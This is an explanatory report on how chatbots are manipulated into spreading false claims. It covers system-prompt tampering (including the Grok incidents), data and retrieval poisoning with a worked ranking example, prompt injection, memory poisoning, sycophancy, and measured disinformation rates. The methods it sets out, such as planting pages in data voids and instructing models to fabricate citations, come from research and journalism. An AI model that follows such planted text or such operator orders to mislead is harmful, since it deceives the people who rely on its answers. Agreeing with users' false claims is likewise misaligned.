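# Misinformation from manipulated chatbots and its effect on public opinion

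## What is a manipulated chatbot, and where can false claims get in?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions about almost anything. Schools, companies and public agencies also run chatbots, usually by renting a model from a large AI developer and adding their own instructions and documents. People ask both kinds about news, medicine, homework and the law, and some of the answers are false.

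Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whatever the reason behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. A manipulated chatbot gives false or misleading answers because someone arranged for it to, by changing its instructions, planting material where it would find it, or adding false text to its training data. That person need not own the chatbot or work for its operator, so a health agency may not know that its own chatbot is repeating a planted claim.

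### One question, five parts

In an invented example, a parent asks the chatbot on a county health department's website whether a boy with a cold can still have his measles vaccine on Friday. The right answer is yes, since a mild cold is no reason to postpone. The department is the operator, meaning the company, school, agency or person that sets up a chatbot on top of a model and decides its instructions. Five things shape the reply, and a false claim could come in through any of them.

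The chatbot is built on a language model. A developer trains the model by running a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers until the network predicts the next word well. The model is then trained further on sample answers that people wrote or rated, which teaches it to answer questions. Whatever it has learned about colds and vaccines is spread across those numbers, so the department can't open a file and check a sentence about mild colds. Someone who got enough false vaccine pages into the training text, or false samples into the later training, might change the chatbot's answer. This is called data poisoning. The people in a position to try it include the developer's own staff, contractors who write the samples, and anyone who publishes the kind of pages that developers collect. If it worked, the fault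 would affect the department and every other operator renting the same model.

The department gives the model a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. It might tell the model to stick to county health services, write plainly and send emergencies to the emergency number. The software places this text before each parent's question, and the model processes the two together. One extra sentence saying that vaccines are dangerous for a child with any illness could change the answer for every parent as soon as it was saved. Adding it takes no retraining and hardly any skill. The operator could do it, as could an employee with access, a contractor who maintains the site, or an intruder with a stolen password.

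The model's training ended before anyone scheduled Friday's clinic, so the department also needs retrieval, the step in which a chatbot fetches web pages or stored documents and bases its answer on them. Software turns the parent's question into a search, picks the few passages that match best and pastes them into the model's input. A passage that matches well is about the right subject but may still be false. If the search covers only the department's own documents, a saboteur needs a way to change those, such as a job editing the clinic handbook. If it covers the open web, anyone with a website can try to plant false claims. They are more likely to succeed in a data void, a subject on which so few reliable pages exist that unreliable ones dominate the search results.

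Besides containing false claims, a page that a chatbot fetches can carry a prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page, document or message that the model treats as an instruction. This works because the model receives the system prompt, the page and the user's question as one run of text. Developers train models to tell instructions from content they should only read, but the training is imperfect.

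Many consumer chatbots also keep a memory of the user, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later ones. If the county's chatbot does this, a note that the boy is fourteen months old would help, but a false note that he once reacted badly to a vaccine would distort the advice this Friday and for years afterwards. The false note could come from a mistake by the parent, from someone else using the same account, or from hidden text in a document that the parent once asked the chatbot to summarise. Only one family would get the bad answer, so nobody else is likely to notice.

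The last place false claims can get in is the conversation itself: the question, the messages before it, the chatbot's own earlier replies, and anything the parent pasted or uploaded. If the parent pastes in a neighbourhood group post that warns against vaccinating a child with a cold, the warning becomes part of the model's input, and whoever wrote the post may influence the reply without ever using the chatbot. An earlier mistake by the chatbot can have the same effect, because the model bases each reply on the text already in its input.

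These routes differ in how much influence they give an attacker and how hard they are to use. The system prompt gives the most control over a single chatbot, but few people have access to it. Anyone can publish a false claim on the open web, though the page still has to appear in the chatbot's search results. A claim planted in training data might reach the users of many chatbots at once, but the attacker would have to wait a long time and couldn't be sure the claim would survive. Some routes are also easier for a defender to check. The health department could read its system prompt and clinic handbook in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to inspect what the model has learned.

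### Error, agreement and manipulation

Chatbots can give false answers even when nobody has planted false information, because the likeliest continuation of a text is not always true. A false answer alone therefore does not show that someone manipulated the chatbot. Retrieving sources reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. New York City's chatbot, for example, gave the public false answers over a long period.

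New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners with local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Reporters from the local newsroom THE CITY (2024) and a partner organisation tested it with questions a business owner might ask. It answered that an employer could take a share of workers' tips, that a shop could refuse cash, and that a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The city responded with a more prominent warning not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it answered yes.

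The chatbot was still unreliable nearly two years later. When auditors for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) asked about disposing of business rubbish, it replied that it had no information. They repeated the question and got a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. This is common in such systems because most chatbots pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, and a small change of wording can send the search step to different pages.

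It is harder to say how often MyCity was wrong. The city's technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors objected that it had divided by the wrong total. If it had counted every question asked, they said, the weekly figures for August 2025 would have ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Even these rates rely on the office's own grading, and the lowest implies that about one question in seven went without an accurate answer. The auditors also pointed out that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August 2025 gave it a thumbs down. These ratings are a weaker guide than the recalculated rates, because users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months and people with a complaint are probably the most likely to rate an answer.

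In January 2026, Zohran Mamdani, the city's new mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its beta test had ended, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), published in July, confirms the removal and also reports that city offices use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails.

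Nobody had attacked MyCity, and its operator wanted correct answers and pointed it at official pages, but it still advised employers to break the law. A hostile insider who wanted employers to take their workers' tips could have produced the same reply. To tell sabotage from error, an investigator has to check who edited the system prompt and which pages the search step fetched, or compare a great many answers. Planted claims lean towards somebody's interests, whereas ordinary errors tend to follow no such pattern. This is only a rule of thumb, since one out-of-date page in the document store can produce the same wrong answer every day.

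Agreeing with the user is a separate failing, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the parent had written that vaccinating a child with a cold is dangerous, and asked the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot may agree even though nothing in its instructions or sources supports the claim. Training on human ratings is part of the cause, because people tend to rate agreeable answers well. No one has tampered with the chatbot in this case, since the claim came from the user. But a propagandist can still exploit sycophancy by spreading a rumour in the usual ways, so that worried people ask a chatbot about it and the chatbot confirms it.

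### How many people ask

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About a quarter use them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

News is a minor but growing use of chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports another Pew survey, which found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. About 65% never did, and only 1% preferred to get their news this way. Among those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure leaves out falsehoods convincing enough to go unnoticed.

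Weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*. The University of Oxford, where the institute is based, says the survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, noted that the survey found no rise in the United States or Britain. Pew did find an American increase, but it asked about getting news from chatbots "at least sometimes" rather than weekly, so that increase may consist largely of occasional users.

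The Reuters Institute also found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source, which suggests that fewer than half of users routinely check an answer's source. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. If someone has tampered with the chatbot, it could mislead these users about which sources to trust as well as about the news itself.

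People more commonly use chatbots for health questions than for news. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that in June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of these users called the information unhelpful, but that doesn't show it was accurate, because someone who asks a chatbot what a rash means often can't judge whether the reply is correct.

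Schoolwork tops both. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey from the autumn of 2025 in which 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of it with their help. The research organisation RAND found that 62% of students from middle school to college were using AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% that May, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) put the share at 70% of teenagers by August 2026. The surveys differ in age range and questions, so they do not form a single trend, but the latest figure from each is above half. Only 27% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey said a teacher had ever talked with them about what AI is and how it works.

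Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so many people read machine-written answers without opening a chatbot. Like the chatbots, these summaries combine a model with retrieved pages. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. A planted web page used in such a summary therefore has a far larger potential audience than the 15% who use chatbots for news.

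### Three separate questions

Public debate about manipulated chatbots often treats three separate questions as one: whether a chatbot can give a false answer, whether the reader believes it, and whether public opinion changes as a result. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no. For example, the parent whose boy has the sniffles but no fever might read that the vaccine is dangerous, doubt it, and call the clinic. Or the parent might believe it and cancel the appointment, but vaccination rates in the county might not change.

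The share of adults who come to believe a false claim from a chatbot can be much smaller than the share who use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections in mid-October 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of them met a particular planted claim, and that one in five of those came to believe it. That would be 0.16% of adults, or about one in 600, which could matter in a very close race but would be too small for almost any opinion poll to detect. The true figure might be higher, because believers talk to their friends and search summaries reach many more people. It might also be lower, because some believers would have picked up the claim elsewhere and others will hear it corrected before they vote.

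Researchers study what a chatbot's answers contain by asking it test questions and counting the false replies. They study what readers believe through experiments that randomly assign people to different conversations and measure their opinions before and after. Public opinion is the hardest to study, because television, social media and relatives also influence people, and researchers can't rerun an election without the chatbot to compare the results.

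## What happens when the people who run a chatbot tell it to mislead?

The most direct way to make a chatbot say something false is to instruct it to do so in the system prompt. Researchers who tried this in 2025 got false health answers from all five models they tested, without changing the models themselves.

### Why a system prompt has so much power

Developers train models to follow operators because operators need them to. A bank wants a chatbot that sticks to banking, a language school wants one that answers only in Spanish, and a game studio may want a villain who lies. Many of the sample answers used in training therefore follow an operator's instruction. As Geng, Li and colleagues explain in *Control Illusion*, developers expect an operator's system instructions to take precedence over conflicting user messages, although models don't enforce this ranking reliably.

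Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's stops a prankster from getting the county health department's chatbot to break its rules. But a model can't distinguish an honest operator from a dishonest one, so the same ranking makes it harder for a parent to get the truth from a sabotaged chatbot.

The model doesn't need to learn new falsehoods, because its training text already contained many false accounts of how HIV spreads alongside accurate ones, as well as thousands of medical papers whose style it can copy. An instruction to answer wrongly in a scholarly tone makes it more likely to present false claims in that style, just as a request for a pirate story makes it more likely to use pirate talk.

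Operators who want a chatbot to mislead have to get past its guardrails, the training, instructions or filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful or false answers. Guardrails are hard to set because some requests for false statements are innocent. A teacher needs wrong options for a multiple-choice test, and a nursing school may want a simulated patient who believes in a quack cure. Guardrails loose enough to allow these requests may also allow a malicious operator's requests.

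The parent sees only the answer, which appears under the county's logo and reads as fluently as a correct one. Asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't help much, because the operator may have told it to keep them secret, and its answer may be made up.

### Five models and ten health questions

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) measured how well guardrails held up against a hostile operator in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They reached five models through application programming interfaces, which let a business's software send text to a rented model, just as a contractor building a chatbot for a health department would. They instructed each model at the system level to answer health questions incorrectly and convincingly, then asked it ten questions, twice each.

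The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the questions, which came from common online discussions and included whether vaccines are safe, whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, what spreads HIV, and whether garlic works better than antibiotics. The score was the number of answers that were health disinformation, so it does not distinguish a mildly misleading answer from a deadly one.

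Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.2-90B Vision and xAI's Grok Beta each produced disinformation in all 20 of their answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The false answers included claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV is airborne and that diets cure cancer.

Many of the answers looked well researched. According to the Cyprus Mail, the researchers had also told the models to include precise figures, technical language and made-up references credited to real, leading journals. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* gives the example of a chatbot that cited a 2022 Nature Medicine study that supposedly found a 37% drop in sperm concentration among men living near 5G towers. A reader who looked for the study would not find it, and searching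 for the source is one of the few ways a user could catch this kind of manipulation. But most people don't look up references, and a journal's name and an exact percentage make a claim seem already checked.

The 88% applies to models that were instructed to mislead. Ashley Hopkins, the study's senior author, stressed that the results do not reflect how these models normally behave. The figure is also an average over five models, four of which failed every time, so a different choice of models could have changed it substantially. Claude's 40% is imprecise because it comes from only 20 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the true rate under these instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. Two answers to the same question are probably not independent, which would make the estimate less certain still. A real attacker could also keep rewriting the instructions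 until the model complied. Still, Claude's refusals show that a developer could build a model that often resisted an operator's order to lie about health. The researchers did not measure whether anyone would believe the answers.

Newer versions have replaced all five models. In a follow-up study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude refused every request for health disinformation in November 2025, while four other chatbots often complied. However, those requests came from users of the public chatbots. A model that refuses a user's request for disinformation might still follow an operator's instruction to produce it, so the follow-up does not show whether newer models would resist the 2025 attack.

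### Custom chatbots in the GPT Store

Renting a model and building a website around it takes some technical skill, but OpenAI's GPT Store lets people without coding experience make a customised version of ChatGPT and share it with the public. The maker writes the instructions and so is an operator in the sense used here.

Modi and colleagues tested the store separately from the five models. They built a health disinformation chatbot there, kept it hidden from the public and later deleted it. They also searched for chatbots that other people had published, and the University of South Australia (2025), where Modi works, said they found some that "were actively producing health disinformation". The journal abstract is worded more cautiously and describes a search for chatbots that "seemed to respond with disinformation". The caution makes sense, because some makers may sincerely believe that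 a diet cures cancer and have no wish to deceive. This part of the study was exploratory, so it shows that such chatbots existed in the store but not how common they were or how many people used them.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly on Musk's social network X when a user tags it, so a change to its instructions can quickly show up in thousands of conversations. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes several cases from that year.

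In February, X users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Musk, the chatbot's owner, spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change without Musk's involvement and that the company had reversed it.

In a stranger case on 14 May, for several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on farmers that never mentioned baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" but also mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. It did not flatly assert the falsehood, at least in that reply, but it made a baseless claim look like an open question and showed it to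 people who had asked about something else.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person could have had such access, or why nobody noticed at first. Nor did the company name the person or disclose the exact change. Grok itself told users that its instructions required it to treat the genocide claim as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own prompt. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review,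 to have staff monitor Grok around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

In the same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed a programming error. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist whose article TechCentral republished, found that hard to believe because the newly published prompt told Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media. That instruction fits the reply, but to show that it caused the reply, someone would have to ask the same question many times with and without it.

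xAI ran tests of roughly that kind after a worse incident in July. Over the 4 July weekend it had updated the published prompt to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to allow politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a shift to the right, and Fortune (2025) reported a reply saying that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time.

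xAI apologised and blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had added instructions to Grok's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement, which he presents as Grok's own attempt to explain the episode (Willison, 2025). In it, xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find which ones were responsible. It singled out lines that told Grok to be blunt even if that caused offence, to be engaging in the way a person would, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which in a thread full of hate speech produced more of it.

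None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so an operator can apparently make a chatbot produce hateful falsehoods without asking for them. But xAI was investigating its own product, and blaming a stray piece of code is less embarrassing for the company than blaming a deliberate change of policy. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought that Grok's instructions and the material it took from X had probably both contributed. Their account is compatible with xAI's, but outsiders could not rerun the company's tests.

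The New York Times tried to measure the effect of Grok's changing instructions by asking it questions from a political survey at different times. By 11 July its answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). They had moved left on about a third, most of them about social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the changes to simple edits of the prompt, which are quick and cheap to make. Such edits also seem imprecise. An operator can instruct a chatbot to give one particular false answer, as Modi and colleagues did, but a general instruction about attitude may shift answers on different subjects in different directions.

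### What a published prompt can reveal

Because Grok's instructions were public in July, outsiders could read the new ones about media bias within days and compare them with Grok's answers. They could also follow the repairs. Willison (2025) noted a new instruction in the public change log for Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity. Without the log, people would have had to rely on xAI's statements or Grok's answers about itself.

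The log was incomplete, however. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the published history never included the line about bluntness, one of the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and a reader who checked it on the morning of 8 July would not have seen that line.

A complete and accurate copy of the prompt would still not show what the model picked up in training. When xAI released Grok 4 that month, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its prompt contained no instruction to do so and included one to seek out sources from all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

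The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) looked at eight AI developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their main chatbots. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own website and apps, but not those that other businesses write when they use its models. A hostile operator of a county health chatbot would have no reason to publish its real instructions, and a parent could not check that a published version was the one in use. Publication is therefore most useful against mistakes and rogue employees at companies that want the public to trust them.

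### Chatbots under state censorship

The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts from the three Chinese developers it examined, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, so outsiders can only study their chatbots' answers. These companies work under a government that treats some subjects as off limits, so pressure to mislead can also come from the government.

For NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, Lin and Blachez tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted (*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. These failures include refusals as well as answers that repeat the falsehood, and the two groups refused at very different rates. The refusal rates in the table below come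 from *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), in Mediaweek, an Australian trade publication. The last row is the failure rate minus the refusal rate, which is how often the chatbots repeated the claims if every failure was either a refusal or a repetition.

| Share of answers | Seven Chinese chatbots | Ten Western chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to debunk the claim | 53% | 24% |
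| Declined to answer | 24% | 0.5% |
| Repeated the claim | about 29% | about 23.5% |

Refusals therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the gap. The Chinese chatbots repeated false claims only five or six percentage points more often than the Western ones, which is weak evidence of a real difference in a test of just ten claims. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, five Chinese chatbots repeated false claims in 40% of their English responses and gave no answer in another 20%. That audit tested only two of its ten claims on Western chatbots, so it can't support a firm comparison between the two groups.

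Some of the repeated claims could do practical harm. DeepSeek's chatbot wrongly confirmed that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025. A shipping company that believed this might reroute its cargo. The questions it refused to answer included whether Trump had backed Taiwan's unification with China and whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Someone who asks about the petition and gets no answer hasn't been told anything false, but gets no help in rejecting the rumour. Lin and Blachez link the refusals to China's censored media. The refusals cluster on subjects that matter to Beijing, so the missing corrections mostly work in its favour.

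The audit does not show that anyone wrote false claims into a system prompt. The refusals could come from instructions, training or a word filter, and the false answers could come from the pages the chatbots retrieved. The Chinese chatbots relied more on state media than the Western ones did. Sources can matter even when the operator stays the same. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 leading chatbots repeated pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

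The cause matters to the growing number of businesses outside China that build on Chinese models because they are cheap. These businesses write their own system prompts and can choose their own sources, so they may avoid problems that came from the original chatbot's instructions or search results, but any that came from training would stay in the model. NewsGuard's 53% comes from testing the Chinese companies' finished chatbots, so a business would have to test its own chatbot to learn how much of the problem remains.

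## How can outsiders plant false claims in what a chatbot reads?

Anyone with a website can try to plant a false claim in what a chatbot reads. The attempt works only if the chatbot's software picks that page and the model repeats the claim.

### How retrieval picks a page

When the parent asks whether a boy with a cold can have his measles vaccine, the software has to find passages that might hold the answer. It can look for passages that share words with the question or compare meanings, and many systems do both. To compare meanings, a program called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the encoder to give similar lists to texts about similar things. The software prepares the vectors for its stored passages in advance and makes one for the question when it arrives.

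It then scores every passage against the question, usually by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, the formula is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top half, called the dot product, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, so the texts are probably about the same thing, and a score of 0 means they have nothing in common. The software sorts the passages by score and pastes the top few, often five, into the model's input. The model writes its answer from the question and those passages. The score measures only whether a passage is on the subject, not whether it is true.

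Suppose the county's chatbot has only five pages to search and keeps the best three. The vectors here have two numbers, one for how much a page is about vaccinating children with colds and one for how much it is about the Harlow Road clinic. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more. A saboteur has planted one of the pages, a blog post that falsely claims that vaccines at the clinic spoiled in a broken fridge and that a child with a cold must never have a vaccine. The pages, the clinic and the numbers are invented.

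| Page | Vector | Score for "Can a child with a cold have the vaccine?" (1, 0) | Score for "Did vaccines spoil at Harlow Road?" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National vaccine guidance | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| School nurse's guide | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Hospital leaflet | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| County clinic handbook | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Planted blog post | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The software scores the planted post against the Harlow Road question by calculating 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4 and dividing by the lengths, 1 and 5. The result, 0.80, is the highest score in the column. The handbook and the leaflet come next, but they list only the clinic's address and opening hours. Neither mentions a broken fridge, because the fridge never broke. The planted post is therefore the only page with an answer, and the model may well repeat it.

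On the question about colds, the planted post ranks last and never reaches the model. The saboteur could rewrite it to be almost entirely about colds, with a vector of, say, (40, 9). It would then score 0.98 and rank second, but the model would also receive two correct pages, and it has probably learned the right answer in training. To get the model to repeat the false claim, the saboteur would probably have to plant several pages and push the correct ones out of the top three.

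### The hot dog test

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether he could plant a false claim in chatbots' answers. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to the extract from his report in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Some of the answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying the article was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

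The chatbots had fetched the page from the web. Training data can hardly be the explanation, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers do not retrain their models overnight.

Germain's false claim was easy to plant because nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for it, so a single page could dominate the results. People rarely write about things that don't happen, so no article said that technology journalists do not compete at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain contrasted this with a question about Plato's main ideas, on which a huge number of sources agree.

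Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article ranking herself first, but the chatbot she targeted still named Germain. He thought the most likely reason was that his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false. However, coverage of a hoax also gives a chatbot the correction. When Gizmodo checked soon afterwards, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story fake. The companies may have intervened, or the chatbots may have found the news reports.

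The correction did not extend to Germain's other hoax, an article about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. After the BBC report came out, a Scientific American interviewer typed that subject into Google while talking to Germain, and the summary described the feats of two officers Germain had made up.

Germain's test shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. It is also unclear whether Claude succeeded because it filtered out the page as unreliable or because it had not found it yet. The commercial examples he collected matter more than the hot dog example. In one, a brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to describe its products as free from side effects. In others, answers about hair transplant clinics and gold investments came straight from the sellers' press releases. Sellers write many of the pages on these subjects, and there are few independent reviews.

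A similar hoax worked with an invented disease. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team published two blog posts and two research papers about "bixonimania", a supposed eye condition linked to screens. The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one admitted that it was made up, but some scientists still cited them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Chatbots sometimes brought it up when asked about discoloured eyelids, so a patient could have received the false diagnosis without having heard of the disease.

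Google updated its spam policy in May 2026, soon after the BBC's reporting and perhaps in response to it. The policy bans attempts to trick Google's search systems into featuring a page, and it now explicitly covers AI-generated answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google told reporters the update only clarified rules it already enforced. The policy gives Google clear grounds to act against a page like Germain's once Google finds the page, but it doesn't help the model recognise such a page, and it doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots.

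### How often planted documents work

Researchers can build their own retrieval systems and attack them to measure how often the attacks succeed. The table compares three such experiments: *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026). "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text. In all three experiments, the attacker knew the question in advance.

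| Experiment | Planted per question | Size of collection | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 texts | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | Add texts, but not read the collection or query the model | 91% to 99% of answers gave the attacker's claim |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 document | About 115 to 9,100 texts | Add one document, without knowing which model or encoder the system used | 61% to 91% of answers gave the attacker's claim |
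| Shah and Ozgur | 1 article | 15,476 articles in four invented webs | Put the article first in the search results | GPT-5's correct answers fell from 65.1% to 18.2% |

The PoisonedRAG figures are for PaLM 2, a Google model that is now retired. Although the collection held millions of texts, its size matters little if the model sees only five passages. The software kept five passages per question and the researchers planted five, so their texts filled nearly all the places. When the software kept more than five, correct passages got in and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore objects that such attacks work only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

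In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks succeed less often when more correct texts are available. They used a standard set of questions for which the software usually found only one correct text, then added more correct texts to the collection in two stages. The success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. (It started lower than in the original study, probably because they used a different model.) This is the best evidence that well-covered questions are safer, but they are not completely safe. The success rate of an attack designed to get the most out of each planted text fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%, and on another set of questions it was still 44% after both additions.

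The same benchmark gives two more reasons to think that a real attacker would succeed less often than the headline figures suggest. Attacks were less effective in longer conversations, because the software rewrote each question to reflect earlier messages and no longer searched for the exact words the attacker had prepared for. Systems that retrieve only when the model seems unsure also rarely picked up planted text on questions the model could answer alone. All ten models the researchers tested were vulnerable, but Claude resisted much better than the others.

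Lu and colleagues got high success rates from a single document by presenting the false claim as new information. Their documents state that the correct answer used to be accepted, then describe invented discoveries that supposedly overturned it. A model that also reads a correct page can then treat that page as out of date. One example gives Hugh Grant's name for a part that Greg Wise played in the 1995 film Sense and Sensibility, and claims that archivists have corrected the old cast lists. However, the models were small, and two of the three collections had 200 texts or fewer. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, in the collection of about 9,100 texts. This may be because the planted document had to compete with more texts there, although the questions were also different.

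The storytelling may not add much. When each attack used one document, ToxicRAG beat the best rival attack by 0 to 11 percentage points. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a false passage relevant to the question lowered a model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, and that rewriting the passage in different styles made little difference. Irrelevant false passages did hardly any harm, with one exception. If that holds generally, an attacker mainly needs to get the model to read a relevant false claim, and the writing style matters little.

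An accurate page can also mislead a chatbot. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. On the county's website, for example, a chatbot might find a correct page about postponing vaccines for severely ill children and apply it to a boy with the sniffles, and a fact-checker reviewing each page would find no error.

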